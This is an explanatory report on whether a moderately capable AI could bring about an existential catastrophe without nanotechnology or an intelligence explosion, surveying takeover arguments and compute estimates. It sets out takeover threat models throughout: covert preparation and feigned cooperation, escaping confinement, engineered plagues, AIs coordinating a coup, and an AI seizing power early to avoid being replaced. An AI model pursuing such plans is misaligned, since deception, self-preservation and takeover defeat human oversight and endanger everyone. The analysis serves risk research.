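# Can a moderately capable AI pose an existential risk without nanotechnology or strong self-improvement?

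## What does the question mean, and why did nanotechnology come into it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's ability to shape its future. In the best-known accounts of how this might happen, an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one still, until the result is a superintelligence, a system far beyond the best humans in nearly every field, including science and strategy. Writers call this process strong self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion. The superintelligence then invents molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. With these machines, it no longer needs people and can kill them all at once.

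Many readers find one of these two steps implausible. The question is whether a moderately capable AI could still cause an existential catastrophe without either of them. "Moderately capable" here means about as able as skilled people at most computer-based work, perhaps better in some fields, but not vastly better overall.

### Which catastrophe?

The answer may depend on which catastrophe we mean. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The main form of that loss is disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them and cannot regain control. A takeover happens when AIs gain control of the world against people's will. It would often lead to extinction or disempowerment, but not always. If AIs seized the world's governments and lost them again ten years later, that would be a takeover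 without an existential catastrophe, however many people died. Extinction can also happen without a takeover, if an AI releases something that kills everyone and then shuts down itself when the power stations stop.

These outcomes differ in whether the AI needs robots. Alexey Turchin, a writer on global catastrophic risks, points out in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI needs no robots to kill everyone and itself, or to rule the world if it keeps people alive and makes them do the work. Only an AI that intends to survive without people needs machinery that runs without human labor. So a moderately capable AI might be able to do either of the first two while still being decades away from the third.

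*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes AI that destroys humanity rapidly from AI that gradually comes to control the future by accumulating power and resources. The gradual version could end in disempowerment without anything recognizable as an attack. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain every one of us, and he explicitly excludes subtler harms such as manipulation.

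The question here is what an AI could do, which is separate from whether it would want to. Grace breaks the usual case for AI risk into three claims: that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad by human lights, and that a set of such systems could take the future out of human hands. Only the third is about ability. To isolate it, Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and to consider how the fight would go. He starts with ability because very few things on Earth could end civilization if they tried, so he thinks anyone who concludes that AI could should already be worried. The objection that most armies could overthrow their governments and few do is about motive, and it concedes the point about ability. But motive still matters to Karnofsky's premise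 that the AIs cooperate, since whether they would depends partly on what they want.

### The classic argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in a 2014 book on superintelligence. He listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification (the AI improving its own mind), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilization.

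The takeover then runs in four phases. First, researchers make a "seed AI" that gradually becomes useful for improving itself. Second, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion gives it whichever superpowers it still lacked. Third, it prepares covertly, making a long-term plan, pretending to cooperate and escaping confinement if it has to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting with a strike that removes all human opposition. Nanotechnology comes into the last two phases. A self-copying weapon needs only a microscopic starting stock, so the AI could spread it thinly over the whole globe unnoticed. Bostrom imagined tiny factories springing up everywhere at a set time to produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots.

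He also mentioned plainer methods in the same passage. The AI might hijack politics, manipulate financial markets or hack into existing weapons, so it would not need to invent its own. His only reservation was that these methods might be unnecessarily slow compared with machinery working at molecular speed. He therefore included the routes that matter most for a moderately capable AI in the original argument, but as secondary options.

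The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the starting point, that a slightly better brain gave humans their dominance and a much better one would therefore give an AI far more. According to the reading guide, he replied that brains had grown much more than that before humans appeared, with no such gain in power, and asked whether a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence automatically brings power, but it is less reassuring than it looks. If raw intelligence did not make humans powerful, something else did, such as numbers or knowledge passed down over generations, and an AI might have those without being a genius.

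Eight years after Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gave the version that most people now argue about. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) In its scenario, a sufficiently powerful AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to one of the many firms that turn them into proteins. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. They form a crude first nanofactory, which builds the real nanomachinery, "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. These spread around the planet on the jet stream, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer.

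Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a powerful enough mind would have some plan at least this good. He uses nanotechnology as the concrete example because people have analysed it in some detail. He also lists other points at which an AI becomes lethal, including when it can build something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked and when it can treat people as "manipulable machinery". Neither requires a nanofactory, but the whole essay is about minds well above the human level.

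The nanotechnology is the part of the plan that requires superhuman ability. Discussing an earlier version of the same scenario, Bostrom noted that the AI needs superhuman skill to design the proteins and to get from the first crude system to advanced nanotechnology. Finding a gullible stranger and talking them into following simple instructions takes only human ability, and so does thinking of the plan, since a human thought of it.

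### What nanotechnology was for

Turchin explains that the story about killer microbes relied on nanotechnology because it solved five practical problems at once. An AI with ordinary machines would face all five.

| Job | What nanotechnology supplies | The trouble with ordinary machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealment | Nobody detects anything until the final strike | People see the robots and factories going up and attack before the AI finishes |
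| Speed of killing | Everyone dies at the same moment | Survivors have time to retaliate |
| Independence from people | The machines run and copy themselves unaided | The AI depends on an electricity supply that people maintain |
| Quick construction | A few weeks for the DNA, a few days for the first copying | A slow build gives rival AIs time to catch up |
| Better computing | The AI moves onto a new, faster substrate with its own energy | It stays in a few data centres, exposed to airstrikes, sabotage and power cuts |

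The jobs are not equally necessary. Concealment and speed help an AI win a fight, but an AI that people had willingly put in charge might never have to fight. Quick construction and better computing give the first AI a lead over other AIs, which matters much less if it has no rivals or if the other AIs are on its side. No AI can outlast humanity without independence, though Turchin thinks that ordinary robots could eventually provide it. He also notes that each job gives defenders a chance to intervene, for instance by shutting down DNA synthesis labs.

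### How far away are the machines?

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal looked for the science behind "diamondoid bacteria". Yudkowsky had coined the phrase, and there was no scientific literature under that name. But a related research programme did exist. Eric Drexler had proposed factories that assemble products molecule by molecule, and in the early 2000s a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to make them from diamond-like material. Their method was mechanosynthesis, which forms chemical bonds by pushing reactive pieces together at exact positions instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid or gas. The group hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

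The first task was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. The tool has to bond to the carbon, the carbon has to bond to the surface, and then the bond between the tool and the carbon has to break. In the group's simulations, the carbon attached readily enough, but when the tool pulled away, the lower-energy outcome was for the carbon to come with it. A simulated tool tipped with germanium failed four times out of five, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. A later paper from the group reported reliable placement with better simulations, though titotal doubted this. The tools were also liable to stick to each other.

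The experiments went worse. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images, then switched to silicon. titotal guessed from this record that the kind of nanofactories Drexler described were at least 60 years off at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

Part of that picture is now out of date. In May 2026 a Canadian company's research team, which included Freitas and Merkle, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The team set down nine pairs in an X and also stacked one pair on another to make four-atom chains. The carbon nearly always stayed on the surface, despite the old worry that it would come away with the tool. It did so even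 though the calculated energies of the two competing bonds were almost equal, at 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts. Between 84% and 97% of attempts gave the intended result, depending on the step.

Success depended heavily on the surface and the tool in a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026). On bare silicon without the hydrogen coating, the team placed carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts with the same tool, and could aim for a particular arrangement over no more than about five steps. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms instead, swapping its key germanium atom for carbon. It worked in all 163 attempts, and they used it to carve out structures of about ten missing atoms.

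This is progress on the step that had defeated the earlier project, but it is still very far from a machine that copies itself. The carbon placements took place at 4 kelvin, in a microscope, on silicon rather than diamond. Small error rates also compound, so at 93% success per step, with no way to repair mistakes, a sequence of a hundred steps would finish correctly about once in 1,400 tries.

The critique by titotal refutes the impression that diamondoid machines are an established technology, ready to use. It doesn't show that self-copying nanomachines are impossible, and titotal never said it did. When pressed in the discussion that followed, titotal put the chance that diamond-based self-building factories are possible at between 0 and 10%, but was more than 95% confident that some self-replicating thing more impressive than bacteria is possible if it can be made of any material.

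The main reply in that discussion was that the record of human laboratories is irrelevant, because the question is what a million superintelligences could work out in a few years. titotal answered that experiments would hold them back, since people in a lab work at human speed and an automated lab would take years to build. The crux is how far thinking can replace experiment, which nobody has settled. It hardly needs settling for a moderately capable AI, because titotal's estimates covered the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion. Those conditions are close to the ones in the present question, and the critique is strongest under them.

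### Why so many readers dismissed the whole risk

Turchin thinks much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from multiplying two low probabilities. Many people think superintelligence and nanotechnology are each unlikely, so they think getting both is very unlikely. For example, someone who gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent gets a 1% chance of both.

That calculation has two mistakes. The events are not independent, since a superintelligence would make nanotechnology more likely. More importantly, 1% would be the probability of one route to catastrophe, and the total risk has to include all the others.

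The vocabulary also made AI risk seem less credible. titotal noted that the critic Émile Torres had cited "diamondoid bacteria" as grounds for dismissing AI risk, calling the idea "patently ridiculous". Even Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes AI risk seriously, listed the phrase among the things that made the risk feel unreal.

The dismissive readers had some excuse, because Yudkowsky had written that the lower bounds from nanotechnology were "sufficient to carry the point". If one example is meant to prove the point, a reader who rejects it can fairly ask for another before accepting the conclusion. Karnofsky tried to provide one in the same month, June 2022, by arguing that the danger does not rely on superintelligence at all, and Turchin's essay is another attempt.

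### Where does new technology begin?

Excluding nanotechnology from the question is hard because it has no clear boundary with biology. A bacterium is a self-copying machine with molecular parts. Yudkowsky's scenario starts with proteins in a beaker. Researchers already fold DNA into tiny boxes and have used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Turchin counts programmable organisms that carry out tasks for an AI as a kind of nanotechnology, but his scenario without nanotechnology includes genetically modified viruses.

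The two positions are compatible if we classify a technology by what it can do. An engineered virus can spread unseen and kill, so it could at least partly do the first two jobs in Turchin's table. It cannot repair a power line or run a computation, and it builds nothing except more virus. Turchin also remarks that people could mount such an attack themselves. It therefore makes sense to count a virus made by known laboratory methods as existing technology that a moderately capable AI could use. Organisms that could be programmed to build whatever their designer likes should be ruled out, because they would amount to nanotechnology. Some cases will fall between these two categories.

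The same test applies to other inventions. Better drones and more dexterous robots are ordinary engineering, even where nobody has built them in large numbers yet. The restriction also allows an AI as able as a skilled scientist to do the research such scientists do, including work on more efficient computing or on improving AI. The question excludes only a leap to general-purpose molecular factories or to a mind far above the human level.

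### "Moderately capable" is not one point on a scale

The other half of the restriction is harder to define. Bostrom warned against measuring an AI with a single number. If someone announced that a future system had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would have no idea what it could do. He thought it more useful to list six strategically important tasks and ask which of them a system could do. A full superintelligence would excel at all six, but he thought a more limited system could conceivably excel at only some of them.

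The AI of late 2026 is uneven. It has proved famous theorems and found weaknesses in cryptography, work that few specialists in the world could do, but it is still unreliable at physical jobs that most adults manage without thinking. It is well beyond "moderately capable" in mathematics but falls short of it in a warehouse or a power station. Averaging these abilities would be of little use, because a takeover depends on particular skills. Being able to break codes would help an AI hack into computers, but an AI that is clumsy at physical work might be unable to keep its own electricity running.

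Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of an AI's power. In setting out the basic case, Grace allows that rapid destruction might not take exceptional intelligence, because minds only slightly more capable than ours may be able to come up with highly destructive ideas.

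The restriction to moderately capable AI is partly a thought experiment about how early the danger begins. It doesn't require believing that AI will stop at a moderate level, or ever fit neatly into one. Turchin asks readers to imagine a world where nanobots don't work and no AI can have an IQ above 1000, and he adds that for most people this is a rather normal picture of the world they live in.

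## Can an AI gain a decisive advantage without improving itself?

In Bostrom's account, the AI first improves itself and then takes power. Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, argued that the order might be reversed. An intelligence explosion starts when an AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI and is motivated to build it. An AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination, when it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its liking. These are different skills, and an AI might pass the second threshold before the first.

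Mennen offered only a plausibility argument. Some mental tasks are much easier for AIs than for people, and others are much harder. In 2017 AIs were not yet good at programming other AIs, so it would not have been very surprising if this turned out to be one of the hardest tasks for them. Taking over the world might also be especially hard for them, but Mennen saw no strong reason to think it was harder than programming AIs. An AI that was significantly but not vastly superhuman in some fields might find a weakness that people would never think of. It might also be good enough at engineering other than AI programming to build machines that outcompete people, although Mennen's example was molecular manufacturing, which this report's question excludes.

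The part of this argument that expects AIs to lag far behind at AI research is no longer plausible. Writing code is only part of that research, but it was among the first professional skills that AIs acquired. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the leadership of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code.

Mennen's two thresholds also involve different opponents. An AI has to outdo the researchers in one field to start an explosion, but it has to beat everyone, including armies and people with AIs of their own, to dominate the world. Companies also train AIs to do research because it is useful, while nobody is training one to conquer the world. These are all reasons to expect AIs to develop research ability first.

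However, an AI could be better than any human at AI research without causing an intelligence explosion, because each improvement might be harder than the last. It might then be the best AI researcher in the world for years without becoming a superintelligence, and it would have those years to get better at taking power. Mennen's claim that neither order is the default is therefore too generous when applied to research skill and skill at taking power, but reasonable when applied to an explosion and skill at taking power.

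### Which skills, and how good?

A year before Mennen, people were debating whether to expect a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes superhuman within a short time and nobody can control it any longer. Kaj Sotala (2016) argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a hard takeoff would be sufficient for a decisive advantage but not necessary. Plausibly, an AI needs only some offensive ability that exceeds humanity's ability to defend itself. We can take this for granted if the AI is vastly better at everything. Otherwise, we have to ask which skills it needs and how good it has to be at each.

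In Sotala's example, an AI is better at biological attack than people are at biological defence, and is moderately skilled at logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate human society, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned buildings and equipment. It needs exceptional ability only in biological attack. Whether it could rebuild afterwards is a separate and difficult problem.

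How exceptional an AI must be to gain a decisive advantage depends on how much easier attack is than defence. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from new technology first, because they are nimbler than institutions and because destroying something is easier than protecting it. Defenders also have to stop every attack, since an attacker needs only one success. A single plague can cost millions of dollars to contain, and an attacker may be able to produce a new variant whenever a new vaccine appears. If attack is that much easier, a small edge in one crucial field might be enough. Then the questions people usually argue about, such as how far intelligence can rise above the human level and whether self-improvement soon hits diminishing returns, wouldn't matter much.

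But Schneier also says that society still wins most of the time, since the attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the attacker's advantage is clearest for a single act of harm, like a hijacking or a stolen database, and a decisive advantage takes much more than that. The AI has to do so much damage, or gain so much control, that nobody is left who can retaliate. Sotala shows that the required edge might be small, but whether it is depends on the particular weapon.

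The AI's goals also affect how much skill it needs to take over. Sotala compares an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi with one that wants people now alive to be happy. The first can accept any number of deaths to remove a threat to its calculations. The second has to take over in a way that spares most people, which probably requires more sophisticated abilities. The same AI might be able to win a war of extermination but not carry out a bloodless coup, so its ability to take over can't be assessed entirely apart from its motives.

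An AI's advantage also depends on how much its attacks would harm the AI itself. Nations generally avoid using engineered pandemics because the disease could spread to their own people. An AI has no body to infect, so it could use such a weapon more freely. But it may depend on electricity from power stations that people run, in which case an attack that wrecked the economy would also wreck its own supplies. It would risk less if it could limit the damage to its opponents.

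All this assumes the AI can wait until it is ready, but it may not be able to. Sotala notes that if it expects people to destroy it soon, it may attack even when it is unsure that it could rebuild. To the AI, a small chance of surviving could be better than none. An AI might therefore start a war that it isn't capable of winning, and some failed attempts could still kill an enormous number of people.

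### Why an AI might not want a successor

An AI that could build a better AI might decide against it. Like human developers now, it would have to work out how to make a more capable mind that shares its maker's goals. If it couldn't, it would be giving control of the future to a mind with different goals. Mennen mentioned this possibility briefly, and the law professor Peter Salib made the fullest case for it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He thinks the incentives are more complicated than in the classic arguments, which assume that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves.

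In a shorter version of the paper, Salib argues that an AI upgrading itself would face the same risk as one building a separate successor. If its goals shifted during the upgrade, the upgraded AI would want to protect its new goals, so the original AI couldn't rely on its later self to correct the mistake. It would have to see the shift coming and stop in time. Salib doubts that it could, unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a neural network is doing from the numbers inside it.

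As Mennen recognised, the argument fails if the AI has an explicit description of its own preferences, since it could give that description to its successor. Current AIs have no such description. Whatever goals they have are spread across billions of numbers adjusted in training, and can't simply be copied into a new design. The argument also fails for improvements that leave an AI's goals unchanged, such as running on more or faster processors.

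The AI also has to understand the risk of improving itself before it learns how to do it. On the Lawfare podcast, Salib said that self-improvement is less dangerous than the standard story suggests in cases where the ability to see this risk emerges first. An AI that learned how to improve itself first might go ahead.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. That gives an AI a reason to want the upgrade, but doesn't explain how its goals would survive the change. A human offered a pill that doubled their intelligence and randomly changed what they cared about might well refuse it.

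The biggest weakness in Salib's argument is that companies will build the next model whether or not the current one approves, and they already use the current one to help. An AI that didn't want a successor would have to stop people from making one. Much like Sotala's threatened AI, it would expect something with different goals to replace it within months or years. So reluctance to self-improve isn't very reassuring, because although it makes an AI less likely to start an intelligence explosion itself, it also gives a moderately capable AI a reason to seize power early.

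### Could gradual progress put one AI far ahead?

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project could gain the ability to take over the world even if AI progresses steadily across many companies and countries. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would gain this ability. Many people who doubt the intelligence explosion also expect steady, widespread growth, but they conclude that no single AI could take over because rivals would always be close behind.

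He began with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought Germany in 1939 would have had roughly a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and everything happens 10 to 100 times faster in future, a lead of four months to three years should be enough.

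Kokotajlo then argued that one project could get that far ahead without producing more innovations than all the others combined. In his model, each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secret innovations has the most to work with, so it progresses slightly faster and pulls further ahead. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a company could keep secrets for a few years more easily than a whole economy could for 30. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States.

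He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had made a mistake here by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose everyone together finds 10 important ideas a year, the leader has 30 that nobody else has, and everyone then speeds up tenfold.

| | Before the speed-up | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas found per year | 10 | 100 |
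| Lead needed to dominate the world, in years | 30 | 3 |
| The same lead, in ideas | 300 | 300 |
| What the leader's 30 secret ideas are worth, in years | 3 | 0.3 |

The leader starts with 30 secret ideas, which put it three years ahead, and it will need a lead of the same length after the speed-up. But by then those 30 ideas will give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it has to increase its stock of secret ideas to 300.

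Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what would happen if every project kept all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. In the discussion below the review, he said that this led to something close to the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to get a decisive advantage.

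Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of between four months and three years would be enough, and that leads of this size are reasonably common in technology today, but he no longer thought a leader could easily keep one. He also thought the leader would probably succeed if about 30% of the important research happened inside one company when the speed-up began. That is easier to imagine now that companies use unreleased models to do their own research. They also guard the results. When Anthropic let outsiders study its research in 2026, it removed much of the evidence from the published report, saying that the evidence could help other developers. But if several companies speed up together, secrecy alone won't give any of them a three-year lead.

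The retraction also matters less for our question than it might seem, because Kokotajlo was asking whether one project could get ahead of all the others. AIs could have a decisive advantage over humans without any of them being ahead of the rest. Mennen added this point after a reader observed that, without an intelligence explosion, people would probably sell many roughly human-level AIs worldwide. Since progress would be slow, many AIs might become strong enough to overpower humanity at about the same time. By the time of his review, Kokotajlo had something similar in mind, describing powerful AI systems joining in a coup to replace the old order with one they preferred. The AIs would have to cooperate, but none would need a lead over the others.

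### How long would AI stay near the human level?

Another objection is that AI may be only moderately capable for a very short time. In a written conversation in late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how long AI would take to pass through the range of human ability. Yudkowsky said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies but weren't much good at science. His main evidence came from games. Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players, and chess programs had taken longer, so he thought the time AI needs to cross the human range was getting shorter. He conceded that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein was a little wider than he used to think.

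Yudkowsky also had reasons to expect sudden jumps. Human brains can't grow at will or merge with each other, but people could plausibly run more and more of an AI. Human history also had a threshold, when something like communication or culture appeared, and he guessed that the history of AI would have strange thresholds too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that AI's impact should be smoother because people will fill in whatever AIs can't do at each stage. He suggested that culture made a sharp difference to our ancestors because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from, whereas AIs are developing in a world that already has one. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and something similar was among his reasons for expecting AI to have little effect on GDP until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely.

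In mathematics, AI has since followed the pattern of Yudkowsky's games, going through the whole human range in about three years. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2026. But Ngo had predicted in his conversation with Yudkowsky that mathematics would be like Go, and that AI could do it with fairly shallow thinking. AI is progressing much more slowly at physical work. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AIs in 2027 to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

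So AI can pass through the human level quickly in one skill and stay below it in another for years. Even if Yudkowsky is right about science, the objection implies only that a moderately capable AI would soon be replaced by something more dangerous, not that it would be harmless. A moderate stage that lasted only a year would leave less time for an attack, but an AI that expected a more powerful replacement would also have less reason to wait.

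### Faster research is not yet a runaway loop

The best evidence on how fast this is happening comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

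The estimate is rough. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the gains on messier work may be smaller. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

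A better method can also speed up progress for a while, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress since 2023 had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times faster than others. METR also thought that factors other than AI probably played a larger role than AI did in late 2025.

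If AI is responsible for most of the doubling, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. An AI's overall ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. Researchers speed up only the second, so software progress must be about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that software progress grows with the square root of each. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, making software progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries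 are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The median answer in a March 2026 staff survey had been four.

AI that speeds up research leads to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to make up for the next one being harder. Otherwise, if AI makes research twice as fast, progress could stay at that new speed or slow down again.

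For example, suppose AI software becomes twice as good in a year, and this doubles the amount of research the AIs can do. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it will take nine months, the one after that will take less than seven, and progress will keep accelerating. If it takes three times as much work, it will take 18 months, and progress will slow down. But suppose, as Cotra does, that experiments matter as much as labour, and that the computing power for them stays fixed. Doubling the labour then makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. Progress slows down even in the first case, because each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. An observer who knew only that research had become twice as fast couldn't tell which of these cases applied.

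The sceptics mostly think that later improvements will be too hard. The futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the explosion wasn't close. In Smith's summary, his reasons were that AIs could still automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in ability would bring a smaller speed-up, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's estimate has made the last reason out of date, but not the others. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the one before. METR, by contrast, saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

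Forecasters who know all this still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance of a runaway loop within three years. He meant that AIs would come to use a fixed stock of computing power many orders of magnitude more efficiently before the process fizzled out. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of such a loop above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

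AIs already help build better AIs, so "no self-improvement" could only turn out to be true if it means no intelligence explosion. On Erdil's numbers, there probably won't be one for at least the next three years, which would leave a long period of moderately capable AI. On Kokotajlo's view, that period might last only a year or two.

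## Could large numbers make up for modest ability?

A single AI with the abilities of a skilled office worker could not conquer the world. But whoever trains such an AI can run a vast number of copies, and Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that together the copies would be dangerous. He compares them to highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would have reason to worry about such people even if none of them was a genius.

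### Where the figure of 300 million comes from

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the hardware that trained a model can afterwards run a very large number of copies. To estimate how many, Karnofsky used an earlier report by Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI would need. He supposed that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely on a computer. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

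If the training took a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, the machines would have to be four times as powerful, and they could run 1.2 billion. Karnofsky speaks of several hundred million copies running for about a year each, which he notes is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and between 5 and 10% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. The share is larger when measured in hours. A full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so 300 million copies running nonstop would work as many hours as 1.3 billion employees.

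Karnofsky assumed a running cost one tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and a training run that used about ten times as much computing as she expected anyone to have in 2036. He chose these assumptions to describe a world where human-level AI arrives fairly early. On Cotra's central assumptions it would arrive later, and he says there would be more copies.

### How does this compare with real fleets?

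The online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book guesses, in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, that about 200,000 instances (running copies) of OpenAI's GPT-5 were active at any given time in August 2025. Karnofsky's 300 million is 1,500 times as many, or about 10.6 doublings. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an Epoch AI finding listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). If the number of instances grew at that rate, it would reach 300 million in a little over six years, in late 2031. OpenAI's own computing has grown about as fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's power use at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later.

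Better software could close the gap sooner. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If that continued and developers spent all the savings on running more copies of the same model, they would be running 1,500 times as many in just under three years. In practice, they spend much of the savings on more capable models, and the two trends partly overlap because newer chips contribute to both.

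The gap comes from Karnofsky's assumption about how much hardware is available, since his estimate of the computing power each copy needs holds up well. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce one token (a word or piece of a word). Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would therefore produce between 170 and 1,000 tokens a second. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour, so it needs to produce only 28 to 280 tokens a second to keep up. But OpenAI had about 10²⁵ FLOP a day for running its models in late 2025, and 300 million copies using 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each would need about 260 times as much.

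Other estimates are much higher than 200,000, mostly because they count something else. Epoch AI divided the tokens that OpenAI could generate in a day, about 19 trillion, by the number needed to match a person's working day. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026), a rough calculation on a personal blog, made estimates for early 2026 using methods such as dividing AI companies' revenue by the cost of one AI worker. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of the memory that limits AI chip production to estimate how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model.

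| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If Anyone Builds It, August 2025 | GPT-5 instances running at once | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Workers whose output OpenAI could match, on tasks AI can do | 7 million (range 400,000 to 300 million) |
| 01.me, early 2026 | AI workers worldwide, on a 40-hour week | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye, chips made 2025–2027 | Full-time employees whose hours the most capable agents could match | 140 to 700 million |
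| Li and Bye, same chips | The same, with a cheaper model | 8 billion |

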